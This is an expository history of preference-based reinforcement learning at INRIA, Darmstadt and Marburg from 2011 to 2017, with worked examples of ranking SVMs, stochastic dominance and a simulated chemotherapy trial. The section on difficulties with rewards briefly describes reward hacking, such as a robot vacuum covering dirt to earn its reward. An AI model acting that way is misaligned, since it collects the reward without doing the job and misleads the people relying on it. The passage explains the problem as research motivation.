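# Preference-based reinforcement learning at Darmstadt, Paderborn and INRIA, 2011–2017

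## Why researchers replaced rewards with comparisons, and who they were

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) is a family of methods for teaching a machine to act from comparisons of its behaviour. A person looks at two attempts at a task and says which was better, and the program learns from many such judgements. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program receives a numerical score as it acts, and somebody has to write the rule that produces the scores. Between 2011 and 2017, research groups in France and Germany built a series of systems that did not need such a rule.

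Preference-based reinforcement learning is now far better known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies use to train language models on human judgements. Riad Akrour, who began a doctoral thesis on the subject near its start, in 2010, at the French computing institute INRIA, treats the two names as synonyms in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* (2024). Establishing how much RLHF took from the earlier groups requires reading the papers, because a shared idea doesn't prove descent.

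### Reinforcement learning as a treasure hunt

Michèle Sebag, who supervised that thesis, used a treasure hunt to explain ordinary reinforcement learning in a 2013 talk, *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*. A robot moves around an area with a treasure somewhere in it. At each moment, the robot is in a *state*, which here is its position, and takes an *action*, such as a step in some direction. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Running the policy once produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions. The *reward function* assigns a number to each state. A simple one for this example could assign 1 to the treasure's position and 0 to every other position.

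The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. With γ = 0.95, a robot that reaches the treasure after 10 steps earns a return of about 0.60, and one that needs 20 steps earns about 0.36. Since chance can affect where an action leads, the quantity to maximise is an average over trajectories, the expected return of the policy π:

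J(π) = E[ r(s₀) + γ·r(s₁) + γ²·r(s₂) + … ]

where r is the reward function and s₀, s₁, s₂ are the successive states.

At first the robot wanders until it finds the treasure by chance. The algorithm then gives each state along that trajectory a value based on how close it was to the end. On later runs the robot usually takes the action that leads to the highest value, but occasionally tries another. After it has found the treasure enough times, the values cover the whole area, and following them leads to the treasure from anywhere.

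All of this depends on a reward function that a designer writes beforehand. Writing one is easy when the goal is a treasure. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, give robot soccer as a harder case, where a corner is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but nobody can say by how much.

### Four difficulties with rewards

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest account of the difficulties with rewards and lists four of them.

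One problem with rewards is *reward hacking*, where the agent collects the reward without doing the job. A robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera shows no dirt can cover the dirt up. Another problem is *reward shaping*. The reward has to mark the goal and also guide the learner towards it, and these aims can conflict. For example, a treasure-hunting robot that gets a bonus for moving closer may settle in a dead end beside the treasure.

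Some tasks seem to call for an infinitely negative reward, because a certain event must never happen. Infinite rewards break the standard algorithms, so the designer has to pick a finite number. The groups' favourite example was a 2009 study of cancer treatment by Zhao and colleagues, which assigned a reward of −60 to the patient's death. Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues called this "striking though telling" in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011). The number is arbitrary, and because a return is a sum of rewards, enough small gains elsewhere can outweigh any finite penalty for death.

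The same treatment problem illustrates *trade-offs between goals*. A drug dose shrinks the tumour but also poisons the patient, and a single reward requires a fixed weighting of the two effects, which the doctor may be unable to state. In practice designers try several weightings and look at which resulting policy seems right, so they are already judging behaviours, but slowly and indirectly. Akrour calls such tasks a reverse problem, in which people start from the behaviour and work back to the reward.

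The researchers' motives in 2011 were less tidy than the four-part list. Cheng and colleagues argued mainly that numerical rewards are often missing or made up, and that requiring them can waste information. For example, a short look ahead in a game may show that one move is better than another long before anyone knows the final score. The INRIA team had a more practical problem with robots, described below.

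### What a comparison records

A *comparison* is a judgment that one trajectory is better than another, written τ₁ ≻ τ₂. It can also be between two states, or two actions in the same state. Fürnkranz and colleagues point to annotated chess games, where commentators have long marked moves on a scale from "!!" (excellent) to "??" (blunder) and positions with signs such as "white is better". No one can convert these marks into a percentage of games won, but their order is clear. Programs that learned to evaluate chess positions had trained on games against themselves, without using any of this human feedback.

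A learner can store what it gets from comparisons in two ways. A *utility function* U gives every trajectory a number, chosen so that U(τ₁) > U(τ₂) whenever the expert prefers τ₁. The learner can then score new trajectories without asking the expert, and use the function in place of the missing reward. A *preference relation* records only which trajectory is preferred in each pair.

The choice matters because a numerical utility can rank any two outcomes, including those an expert would not. If one treatment shrinks the tumour further and another leaves the patient less sick, an expert may decline to rank them. The preferences then form a *partial order*, in which some pairs are left unranked. Wirth and colleagues note that a single-number utility is guaranteed to exist only if there are no incomparable pairs. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier made the partial order their starting point in 2012,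 while the INRIA team worked with utilities throughout. Assuming a hidden utility forces every trajectory into one ranking, which the expert may never have had in mind. Dropping that assumption means losing mathematical properties that the standard algorithms depend on, and even deciding which of two policies is better on average becomes a separate problem.

Comparisons also have drawbacks. An expert can easily compare two whole trajectories by looking only at their outcomes, but the verdict doesn't show which steps were responsible. The algorithm has to work that out, a problem known as *credit assignment*. Each verdict also carries at most one bit of information, and people get some of them wrong. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) allowed between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings for a whole task, on the grounds that no one would sit through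 many more.

Comparisons also may not cure reward hacking. The designer no longer has to choose −60 or fix an exchange rate in advance, but a learned utility function is an estimate, and Wirth and colleagues concede that methods that use one inherit its errors. A policy that maximises a faulty estimate can go wrong in much the same way as one that maximises a faulty hand-written reward. However, the expert may see the bad behaviour and can then rank it lower in the next round.

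### Why not simply show the machine what to do?

An established alternative to writing rewards was to have a person demonstrate the task. The simplest version, *behavioural cloning*, treats each moment of the demonstration as an example of the right action in that state and trains a program to reproduce it. Sebag notes that the training method wrongly assumes the examples are independent of one another, and that a single error can be fatal.

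*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) assumes that the demonstrator was maximising some unknown reward and tries to recover it, typically as a weighted sum of features such as a car's speed or whether it has hit a pedestrian. The algorithm computes the best policy for its current weights, then adjusts the weights until the demonstration scores higher than every policy it has produced.

In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) contrasted their approach with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in three ways. IRL starts with an optimal trajectory from the expert, whereas their program receives only judgments of its own attempts. IRL uses a model of the environment to solve a full reinforcement learning problem in every round, while their method searches among policies directly. IRL also relies on informative, hand-picked features.

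The only real difference between the two fields is who produces the trajectories. The other contrasts described INRIA's method as it stood in 2012, and by the following year Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag were themselves running standard reinforcement learning inside the loop in *Interactive Robot Education*. Even the remaining difference is not entirely clear-cut, because a demonstration can be read as an implicit preference for that trajectory over every other. Wirth and colleagues observe that many IRL methods carry over to explicit comparisons for that reason.

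Someone who demonstrates a task must be able to do it well, with a body that may differ from the robot's, while someone who compares attempts only needs to recognise progress. In inverse reinforcement learning, the expert supplies all the trajectories and never evaluates new ones, so Wirth and colleagues conclude that the learner cannot improve on the demonstrations. A learner that proposes its own behaviours can find one the expert would not have thought of.

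### The people and the places

The French work came from TAO, a team at INRIA's Saclay centre that also belonged to the national research agency CNRS and Université Paris-Sud. Sebag and Marc Schoenauer supervised Akrour there. Their application was swarm robotics, which uses many small, unreliable robots instead of one good one. In a 2013 talk, Sebag named Symbrion, a project that ran from 2008 to 2013.

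The usual ways of training a robot are hard to apply to a swarm. The goal concerns the swarm as a whole, so there is no ready reward for a single robot. A person can hardly demonstrate one robot's behaviour, and usually does not know what that robot ought to do. Akrour and colleagues liken the problem to designing the behaviour of an ant so that the colony achieves a given task. Simulation is little help either, since the computation it needs grows faster than the number of robots, and the real machines differ slightly from one another. But a person can watch the swarm and say which attempt was better. This is a good argument for comparisons, although the paper's experiments involved no more than two robots.

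The German researchers started with an existing method and looked for new uses for it. Johannes Fürnkranz, of the Knowledge Engineering group at the Technical University of Darmstadt, and Eyke Hüllermeier, then at Marburg, had been developing *preference learning*, the branch of machine learning that trains on pairwise comparisons. With Weiwei Cheng in Marburg and Sang-Hyeun Park in Darmstadt, they applied it to reinforcement learning. The papers of 2011 and 2012 carry a Marburg affiliation. According to Paderborn University's *Prof. Dr. Eyke Hüllermeier*, he returned in 2014 to Paderborn, where he had received his doctorate in 1997.

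The two founding papers appeared in the first volume of the proceedings of ECML PKDD 2011, a European machine learning conference held in Athens that September. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (pages 12–27) came from INRIA, and *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (pages 312–327) came from Darmstadt and Marburg. Within a year each team was discussing the other's paper, and they agreed on how the two approaches differed. INRIA learned to rank whole policies, while Darmstadt and Marburg learned to rank the actions available in a state.

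"School" is a retrospective label for these groups. In September 2013 Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier chaired a workshop at the same conference, held that year in Prague, under the title *Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Feedback* (2013). Their announcement describes research on alternatives to numerical reward as "rather disconnected" and lacking a common framework, which suggests they did not see themselves as leading a school. The workshop did bring the groups together. Sebag gave the invited talk, and the programme also listed Akrour with the INRIA team's latest system, Robert Busa-Fekete with work from Marburg, and Christian Wirth, from Fürnkranz's group, with a first survey of the field. It included outsiders too, among them a team that applied IRL to the medical records of diabetes patients. Researchers outside the three groups also had the idea of using comparisons. Wirth and colleagues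 credit Zucker and colleagues with using comparisons between states in 2010, and Wilson and colleagues with using comparisons between trajectories in 2012.

After Prague, individual researchers linked the INRIA and Darmstadt groups. LRI's *Robust Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2014) lists Fürnkranz as one of two outside reviewers of the thesis Akrour defended on 30 September 2014. In April 2015, according to TU Darmstadt's *Riad Akrour*, Akrour joined Intelligent Autonomous Systems, a robot-learning group at Darmstadt, and worked there with Jan Peters and Gerhard Neumann. Wirth, Akrour, Neumann and Fürnkranz wrote the 2017 survey, which brought together researchers from the INRIA work and both Darmstadt groups, though Neumann had by then left for the University of Lincoln. Akrour went to Darmstadt mainly to study subjects other than preferences. Akrour's 2024 slides give the topic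 of those six years as robotics and entropy regularisation, which keeps a policy's choices varied while it learns.

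## Ranking robot behaviours at INRIA (2011)

In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour and colleagues set out to train a robot from a person's rankings alone, without a simulator. The robot's only information about its own behaviour was its log of sensor readings and motor commands, which did not include, for example, its distance from a target.

### The four-step loop

The method begins with two policies, which the robot runs and the expert puts in order. It then repeats four steps:

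1. The robot demonstrates a new policy by running it for a fixed number of time steps.
2. The expert places the new trajectory in a ranking with all the earlier ones.
3. A learning algorithm fits a utility function to the ranking.
4. The robot searches for a policy that scores well on that function, and the best one it finds becomes the next demonstration.

The last step saves the expert's time because the robot can try dozens of policies, score each with the learned utility function and show the expert only the one it keeps.

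In the second step, the expert may need six comparisons to place a 39th trajectory in an ordered list of 38, even when starting in the middle and halving the remaining list each time. But in the 2011 experiments, the whole placement counts as one call to the expert. A year later, in *APRIL*, Akrour and colleagues reduced the step to one comparison between the new trajectory and the best one so far.

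### Describing a behaviour by its sensor readings

Each policy was a small neural network that turned sensor readings into motor commands. The network's weights define the policy completely, so one could learn a utility function that takes the weights as input.

Similar weights can produce very different behaviour. A tiny change can make the robot turn right at an obstacle instead of left, and everything it does afterwards may be different. Two almost identical lists of weights can therefore belong at opposite ends of the ranking. Because the expert judges the robot's behaviour, the INRIA team fitted the utility function to a description of that behaviour.

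They built this description from the log. At each time step the robot records all its sensor and motor values as one vector. A clustering algorithm starts a new cluster if the vector differs from every existing cluster centre by more than a threshold ε in at least one reading. Each cluster is a *sensori-motor state*. One might correspond to driving forward with nothing in range, another to turning with a wall close on the left.

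The behaviour is then the share of time the robot spent in each cluster. Suppose a run lasts 2,000 steps, and the robot spends 1,500 of them driving through open space, 400 following a wall and 100 pushing against one. Its behaviour is the vector μ = (0.75, 0.20, 0.05). If a later policy produces a fourth cluster, the vector becomes (0.75, 0.20, 0.05, 0), and the old ranking remains usable.

This description requires no hand-chosen features, but it leaves out the order of events. A robot that hits a wall and then escapes can have the same histogram as one that drives freely and then gets stuck. The starting position also affects the shares, and the paper suggests discarding the first stretch of each run to reduce this effect. The surroundings need some variety, because a robot in an empty arena visits only one sensori-motor state.

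### Fitting the utility function

The utility of a behaviour is a weighted sum of its time shares, J(μ) = ⟨w, μ⟩ = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + …, with one weight per cluster. (These weights are separate from the weights of the neural network.) A *ranking SVM* finds them by solving this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C · Σ ξᵢⱼ

subject to ⟨w, μᵢ⟩ − ⟨w, μⱼ⟩ ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ and ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0, for every pair where the expert ranks μᵢ above μⱼ.

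The constraint requires the better behaviour to score at least 1 more than the worse one. If a pair falls short, ξᵢⱼ is the size of the shortfall, and the constant C sets how heavily the algorithm penalises it. The term ½‖w‖², half the sum of the squared weights, favours small weights. A ranking of t trajectories contains t(t−1)/2 pairs, so 39 trajectories give 741 constraints. Later methods penalised violations differently, and the Darmstadt surveys compare the options.

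The paper works out the solution for *RiverSwim*, a toy problem with a row of N states. The learner starts at the left end and moves left or right in each state, with the goal of reaching the right end. How far a policy gets depends only on the first state in which it moves left. The behaviour vector is simpler here than for the robots, with a 1 for each state the policy visits and a 0 for the rest.

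Take six states and three archived policies, which reach states 2, 4 and 5:

- μ₁ = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- μ₂ = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0)
- μ₃ = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0)

The expert prefers whichever policy gets further, so μ₃ ≻ μ₂ ≻ μ₁. Subtracting the vectors in each pair, and allowing no shortfall, gives the constraints:

- μ₂ over μ₁: w₃ + w₄ ≥ 1
- μ₃ over μ₂: w₅ ≥ 1
- μ₃ over μ₁: w₃ + w₄ + w₅ ≥ 1, which the other two already guarantee

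The weights w₁, w₂ and w₆ appear in no constraint, so the smallest choice for them is 0. The smallest possible w₅ is 1. For w₃ and w₄, an even split is cheapest, because (½)² + (½)² = ½ while 1² + 0² = 1. The solution is therefore

w = (0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 0)

and the three policies score 0, 1 and 2. With C at 1, the value in the robot experiments, or higher, accepting a shortfall would not lower the total. (The weights add up to 2, one less than the number of policies. The paper's general statement gives the sum as the number of policies, apparently a slip, and nothing in its argument depends on it.)

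A state's weight reflects only whether the state has separated better policies from worse ones so far, not how valuable the state is. States 1 and 2 get 0 because all three policies visited them, so they explain no difference in rank. State 5 has twice the weight of state 4 only because of which policies are in the archive. If the robot now demonstrated a policy that reached state 3, the weights of states 3, 4 and 5 would all become 1. Akrour and colleagues point out that a weight can therefore rise early in training and fall later.

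The utility function J is close to a learned reward. All the trajectories in an experiment have the same length, so J is an average over time steps of the weight attached to the readings at each step. In 2011 the team used J only to score complete runs, so Wirth and colleagues group the method with those that avoid credit assignment. J does not depend on the network that produced the behaviour, so it can be used with a different kind of controller, and the robot can compute it on board. The team suggested that a robot might use J to adjust its policy as its motors wore out.

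### Searching for something better and new

In the RiverSwim solution, the goal, state 6, has a weight of 0 because no policy has reached it. A policy that did reach it would score 2, the same as the policy that stops at state 5. The same problem occurs with robots, where a newly discovered cluster always starts with a weight of 0.

The search therefore maximises the utility plus a bonus for diversity:

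F(μ) = J(μ) + α · E(μ)

where E(μ) is the difference between μ and the archived behaviour most similar to it. To measure the difference between two behaviours, let a be the number of states that only the first visits, b the number that only the second visits, and c the number that both visit. Then

Δ = (a + b − c) / (√(a+c) · √(b+c))

Δ equals −1 when the two policies visit exactly the same states, and rises as they overlap less. The policy that reaches state 6 is closest to the archived policy that reaches state 5, so a = 1, b = 0, c = 5 and Δ = −4/√30 ≈ −0.73. The table gives the results for every policy in the example, with a small and a large value of α.

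| Furthest state reached | Utility J | Diversity E | F with α = 1 | F with α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (archived) | 0 | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.58 | −0.08 | −1.81 |
| 4 (archived) | 1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| 5 (archived) | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| 6 | 2 | −0.73 | 1.27 | −0.92 |

The policy that reaches the goal ranks first with α = 1, but with α = 4 it loses to the policy that turns back immediately, which is different from the others but useless. The order switches at about α = 2.7.

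The method adjusts α using a rule from evolutionary optimisation. After a demonstration that improves on earlier ones, it multiplies α by a constant above 1, which encourages exploration. After a failure, it shrinks α by a smaller factor, chosen so that a set number of failures cancels one success. In *APRIL*, Akrour and colleagues described this way of selecting the next policy as heuristic, and their work from 2012 to 2014 replaced it with a criterion for choosing informative questions.

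For RiverSwim, the paper proves that the whole loop makes progress. New policies are made by flipping the action in each state with probability 1/N, where N is the number of states. The chance that a flipped copy of the best policy goes exactly one state further is at least 1/(eN), or about one in sixteen for six states. Once that copy exists, the rule selects it, provided α is small enough. The proof requires an expert who makes no mistakes, and it depends heavily on the structure of RiverSwim, where a better policy visits every state that a worse one visits and more. The paper has no convergence proof for any other problem. A robot in a maze does not fit this pattern, since it may have to stop doing one thing to do another.

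For the robots, the team used an evolution strategy, a search by random variation and selection. No formula connects a network's weights to the resulting histogram, so the algorithm cannot calculate how to change the weights. Instead, it makes seven random variants of the best network, runs each one on the robot, computes F from the logs and keeps the one with the best score. In the maze experiment, it did this ten times before each demonstration.

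The robot therefore makes 70 runs for every question to the expert. It needed 39 demonstrations on average to reach the end of the maze, or around 2,600 runs of 2,000 steps each. Wirth and colleagues note as a drawback that the robot has to produce many new trajectories before each query. These are easy to produce in a simulator, but on a physical robot they take time and wear out the machine, and the method was intended for physical robots without a simulator.

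### The experiments

The team ran all the 2011 experiments in the Roborobo simulator for reproducibility, and a program replaced the expert. The simulated robot had eight infra-red sensors with a range of 6 cm and two motor commands, one for turning and one for speed. Its network had 121 weights. With ε set to 0.45, the clustering produced fewer than 1,000 sensori-motor states. All results are averages over 41 independent runs.

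The most informative comparison was with a version called Expert-Only, which relied directly on the expert's preferences instead of a learned utility function. The team also tested novelty search, a method by Lehman and Stanley that ignores the expert and always picks the candidate least like those it has already tried.

In the maze, the robot had to travel from one end to a target zone at the other. A perfect controller needed about 1,000 steps, half the time allowed. The simulated expert preferred the trajectory that came closer to the target, or reached it sooner, and declared a tie when the difference was below 50 units of distance or time. The short range of the robot's sensors made the task harder, because every place away from the walls gave the same readings.

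The full method reached the target after 39 demonstrations on average, while Expert-Only needed 140. Novelty search did worse than both. When the team fitted the utility function to the 121 network weights instead, it brought no improvement over Expert-Only. That result is the paper's best evidence for the behavioural description, because only the input to the utility function differed from the full method.

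In the second robot experiment, two robots controlled by the same network had to explore an arena together. The expert's hidden score was the number of floor tiles that either robot explored while the two were close. Most policies make the robots wander off separately, and the sensors can barely distinguish the other robot from an obstacle. The method needed about a tenth as many demonstrations as Expert-Only. The gain was larger than in the first experiment, probably because there were so many bad candidates to filter out. Novelty search did slightly worse than Expert-Only.

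Novelty search did find an optimal policy sooner on the smallest problem, a four-by-four grid in which the learner had to reach the opposite corner and stay there. It took 20 demonstrations, while the preference-based method needed about 30. The grid allows more than four billion policies but only 6,334 distinguishable behaviours, so trying new behaviours soon leads to the goal. But novelty search makes poor use of the discovery. Over the first 100 demonstrations, it found two optimal policies, while the preference-based method found about 25.

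Random networks mostly produce dull behaviour that a person would struggle to rank, so the team chose the first starting policy for the variety of its readings and the second for being unlike the first. After the first few demonstrations, this did no better than starting at random, and with two robots it may have ended up slightly worse. But the simulated expert ranked trajectories by a hidden score, so it could rank two dull ones as easily as two interesting ones unless they tied. The experiment therefore could not show whether choosing the starting policies this way would help a person.

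The figure of 39 counts correct placements by a program that knew the robot's exact distance from the target. It shows that the learned utility function filters candidates well when the rankings are right, but not how many demonstrations a person would have to watch or what effect their mistakes would have. The team later tested a successor on the e-puck, a small physical robot, in Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, *On-board Robot Interactive Training*. Simulated experts remained the norm elsewhere, and as late as 2024 Akrour told an audience that little was known about how well simulated experts match real users.

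### Too many clusters, and too long a trajectory

Akrour and colleagues considered the growth of the behavioural description to be the method's main limitation. The threshold ε determines how finely the robot distinguishes situations. Halving it can multiply the number of clusters by eight if the readings vary in three independent ways, and by 64 if they vary in six. Each cluster needs its own weight, and all the weights have to be learned from the expert's few dozen rankings. A coarser threshold keeps the number of clusters down, but a single cluster may then contain both a situation that the expert likes and one that the expert dislikes. Akrour and colleagues proposed making fine distinctions only where they were needed.

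They also cautioned that what a person likes or dislikes "might be a fragment of the policy trajectory". In a 2,000-step run, the expert may be reacting to a collision that lasted 50 steps. The ranking SVM can't isolate those steps because it compares the complete histograms. It gives weight to any cluster whose share of time differs between them, including clusters unrelated to the collision. With enough varied rankings, the irrelevant differences should average out, but the method was supposed to work with few rankings.

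The paper suggested *multiple-instance learning*, which applies when a label belongs to a group of items but only some of them are responsible for it. Each trajectory would be a group of fragments, and the algorithm would work out which fragments were responsible for its rank. The team repeated the idea in *APRIL*, where they hoped it would also let a robot learn separate sub-behaviours and combine them. By 2013 Sebag wanted fragments for the more practical reason that long demonstrations are boring to watch. Sebag planned to find interesting starting points and show the expert short behaviours from there. In the OpenAI and DeepMind experiment of 2017, people compared short clips.

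## Ranking actions at Darmstadt and Marburg (2011–2012)

While the INRIA team ranked whole policies, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier, Cheng and Park ranked the actions available in a single state. Their motivating example was annotated chess. In one game they reproduce, a pawn move is marked "?!" (dubious) and a knight capture in the same position is marked "??" (blunder), so the pawn move was the better of the two.

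Commentators also mark positions, but these marks don't fit on the same scale as marks for moves. An excellent move may be the only escape from immediate defeat and still lead to a poor position, while a bad move may miss a checkmate and still leave the player well ahead. The group treated a position mark as a judgment of the play that led to the position, and a move mark as a judgment of the play that starts with the move. Both kinds of mark then apply to trajectories, so the framework in the 2012 paper starts with preferences between trajectories and derives from them preferences between policies, and then between actions.

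### From trajectories to policies

The group assumed only a partial order over trajectories rather than a full ranking. Here τ ≽ τ′ means that τ is at least as good as τ′. If the relation holds in only one direction, one trajectory is strictly better. If it holds in both directions, they are equally good, and if it holds in neither, they are incomparable.

Two treatments can be incomparable without being equally good. If a doctor considered them exactly equal, any small improvement to one would make the doctor prefer it. A doctor who cannot compare them may still be unable to choose after the improvement.

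Policies are harder to compare than trajectories because chance makes each policy produce a probability distribution over trajectories. Without numerical rewards, policies have no average return to compare, so the group used *stochastic dominance*. When all outcomes can be ranked, one policy dominates another if, for every outcome, it has at least as high a probability of doing that well or better. Fürnkranz and colleagues adopted an extension to partial orders that William Massey had published in 1987.

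Their example has four trajectories. A is the worst, D is the best, and B and C lie between them and are incomparable. Policy P produces A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. Policy P′ produces them with probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. For each trajectory, the test adds up the probability of getting it or anything better:

| Outcome | Trajectories included | P | P′ |
|---|---|---|---|
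| At least as good as A | A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 |
| At least as good as B | B, D | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| At least as good as C | C, D | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| At least as good as D | D | 0.5 | 0.1 |

P is never lower, so it dominates P′. No one had to decide how B compares with C or how much better D is than either. But policies often can't be compared this way. For example, a policy that always produces B and one that always produces C are incomparable, as are B and C themselves. A policy is therefore defined as optimal if no other policy dominates it, and there may be many such policies.

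The paper offers these four sets as one reasonable choice but, oddly, they can rank a policy that risks the worst outcome, A, above one that never produces it. For example, one policy might produce A or D with equal probability, and another B or C with equal probability. Both have a 0.5 chance of reaching at least B and a 0.5 chance of reaching at least C, but only the first can reach D, so it dominates. This matters if A is a patient's death. Adding a fifth set, "anything better than A", would make the two policies incomparable.

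Preferences between policies determine preferences between actions. An action is optimal in a state if at least one optimal policy takes it there. Removing all the optimal policies and repeating the test on the rest gives the second-best actions. Continuing this way ranks the actions, possibly with ties. Computing the ranking from this definition is impractical because it would require comparing every possible policy, and the group used a different algorithm.

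### Replacing a classifier with a ranking

The algorithm builds on *approximate policy iteration*, a method that Lagoudakis and Parr published in 2003. It relies on *roll-outs*, simulated runs that start with a chosen action in a chosen state and then follow the current policy. The original method runs several roll-outs for every action in a state and averages their returns. If one action is significantly better than all the others, the method records it as the correct action for that state. It then trains a classifier on these state–action pairs, uses the classifier as the new policy and repeats the process.

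This wastes a lot of information. If two actions are equally good and seven others are clearly worse, no single action wins, and the program discards the state along with all its roll-outs. Preference-based policy iteration keeps whatever comparisons it can make:

1. Choose a sample of states.
2. In each state, run roll-outs for the available actions under the current policy.
3. Compare the actions in pairs, and record a preference wherever one is significantly better.
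4. Train a *label ranker* on the recorded preferences. Its top-ranked action in each state becomes the new policy.

A classifier predicts one label for each input, while a label ranker puts all the labels in order. Here the inputs are states and the labels are actions. The group built its ranker from separate small models, one for each pair of actions. Suppose a cart can push left, push right or do nothing, and in some state the models give these scores:

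- left against nothing: 0.8 to 0.2
- left against right: 0.9 to 0.1
- nothing against right: 0.7 to 0.3

The summed scores rank the actions as left (1.7), nothing (0.9) and right (0.4). Each model needs only the states in which its own pair of actions produced a preference, so the method works even when some preferences are missing. However, the number of models grows quickly, from 3 for three actions to 36 for nine and 136 for seventeen. The authors advised against this ranker for problems with very many actions.

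Cheng and colleagues presented ranking the actions as a compromise between estimating a number for every action and predicting only the best one. A decision doesn't require all those numbers, but predicting only the best action doesn't indicate which alternatives are worth trying.

### The pendulum and the mountain car

The group first tested the method on two standard control problems. In one, a policy balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right with up to 50 newtons, and it succeeds if the pole stays up for more than 1,000 steps (100 seconds). In the other, a policy controls a car that is too weak to drive straight out of a valley and has to rock back and forth to build up speed. It succeeds if the car gets out in under 75 steps.

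Both problems normally have three actions. The group also divided the same range of forces into 5, 9 and 17 actions and added random noise to each. With more actions, neighbouring ones have almost the same effect, so it is rarer for one action to be clearly best. The table shows the share of sampled states that produced any training data.

| Task | Actions | Original method | Preference-based method |
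|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 59% | 74% |
| Pendulum | 5 | 40% | 76% |
| Pendulum | 9 | 27% | 78% |
| Mountain car | 3 | 32% | 45% |
| Mountain car | 5 | 23% | 51% |
| Mountain car | 9 | 15% | 54% |

The gap in the number of comparisons is even larger. Nine actions form 36 pairs. On the pendulum, the preference-based method got a clear result for about 20 of these pairs per state on average, while the original method's answers were equivalent to about two comparisons.

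The extra data led to better policies. As the number of actions grew, the original method succeeded less often, while the preference-based method kept about the same best success rate and usually needed fewer simulated steps. A third version used the label ranker but trained it only on comparisons that involved a clear winner. Its success rate also fell as the number of actions grew, so the benefit came from the additional comparisons, not the ranker.

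All three versions computed their comparisons from numerical rewards, which the group needed for a fair test against the original method. None of the methods tested used the reward estimates directly, as Q-learning does. The experiment provides good evidence that a learner should keep comparisons between mediocre actions, but little evidence about whether learning from comparisons can work as well as learning from rewards.

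The group also tried comparing only two randomly chosen actions in each state. For the same number of simulated steps, this worked worse than comparing all the actions because it produced fewer comparisons. Ten action evaluations give up to 20 comparisons if they cover all five actions in two states, but only five if they cover one pair in each of five states. For the same number of comparisons, there was no clear difference between the two methods. With a human expert, comparisons would be harder to get than simulated steps, so asking about one pair per state might lose nothing.

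### A cancer trial without the −60

The second experiment did not need numerical rewards. It used a simulated chemotherapy trial from *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials* (Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng, 2009), which assigned −60 to a patient's death and +15 to a cure. Zhao and colleagues chose a heavy penalty for death because survival is the main outcome in most late-stage trials. Smaller scores covered changes in tumour size and toxicity (how sick the drug makes the patient). Fürnkranz and colleagues counted eight such scores and four thresholds in the reward function, and Zhao and colleagues had noticed that these choices strongly influenced the results.

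The simulated patient has a tumour of size Y and a toxicity level X, and receives a dose D every month for six months. Each month they change as follows:

change in Y = 0.15 · max(X, X₀) − 1.2 · (D − 0.5)

change in X = 0.1 · max(Y, Y₀) + 1.2 · (D − 0.5)

where X₀ and Y₀ are the starting values. If the tumour disappears, it does not return. The risk of death rises with the sum of Y and X.

The Darmstadt and Marburg group replaced the reward function with a rule for comparing two treatments of the same patient. A treatment the patient survives is better than one the patient does not. If the patient dies under both, the treatments are incomparable. If the patient survives both, one treatment is at least as good as the other only if neither its peak toxicity nor its final tumour size is greater. This last condition, known as *Pareto dominance*, avoids having to decide how much extra toxicity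 a smaller tumour would justify.

The learner trained on 1,000 simulated patients and could choose among four doses: 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. For every pair of doses in a state, the program simulated ten pairs of treatments and applied the rule to each pair. It recorded a preference if one dose won significantly more often. With ten decisive results, a dose needed eight or nine wins, depending on the version of the statistical test.

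The group then compared the learned policy with five others on 200 new patients. Four of these always gave the same dose, and one chose doses at random. On average, none of the six policies was better than another on both toxicity and tumour size. Assigning each patient at random to one of the constant doses could do better than the random policy on both measures, but no such mixture could do better than the learned policy on both. The learned policy also had the lowest death rate, and the difference was statistically significant. The paper reports this result as average ranks, so it does not show how many more patients would survive.

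The five competitors were weak because none of them took the patient's condition into account, which matters a great deal in this model. If a patient has a tumour of 1.5 and a toxicity of 0.5, a month on the highest dose changes these values to 0.98 and 1.25, and a month on the lowest dose changes them to 2.06 and 0.17. The sum is the same, so the risk of dying that month is about 16% either way. The dose cancels out of the sum as long as there is a tumour. Once the tumour is gone, more drug only adds toxicity, so a policy that adjusts the dose to the patient's condition has an obvious advantage over a constant dose. The comparison left out the natural competitor, the policy that Zhao and colleagues learned with the −60. The experiment therefore shows that a learner can manage without the −60, but not that leaving it out gives better results.

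The method also allows trading a death for other benefits. Suppose a high dose kills one patient in ten and otherwise gives a better result on both measures, while a low dose kills nobody. The high dose wins about nine comparisons out of ten, so the program would record it as better. Under stochastic dominance, the two doses would be incomparable, because the low dose has the better chance of survival and the high dose has the better chance of an excellent result. The 2012 paper introduced stochastic dominance as the basis for comparing policies, but neither experiment used it. The cancer trial counted wins, much as Cheng and colleagues had done in 2011 when they defined one action as better than another if its trajectory was more likely to win than to lose.

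### A simulator, many comparisons and no Bellman equation

Preference-based policy iteration needs a simulator that it can start in any state and run any number of times. A doctor, for example, can't return a patient to the same state to try each of four doses ten times and see which works best. The method's developers called this a strong requirement, and INRIA's method was designed to avoid it.

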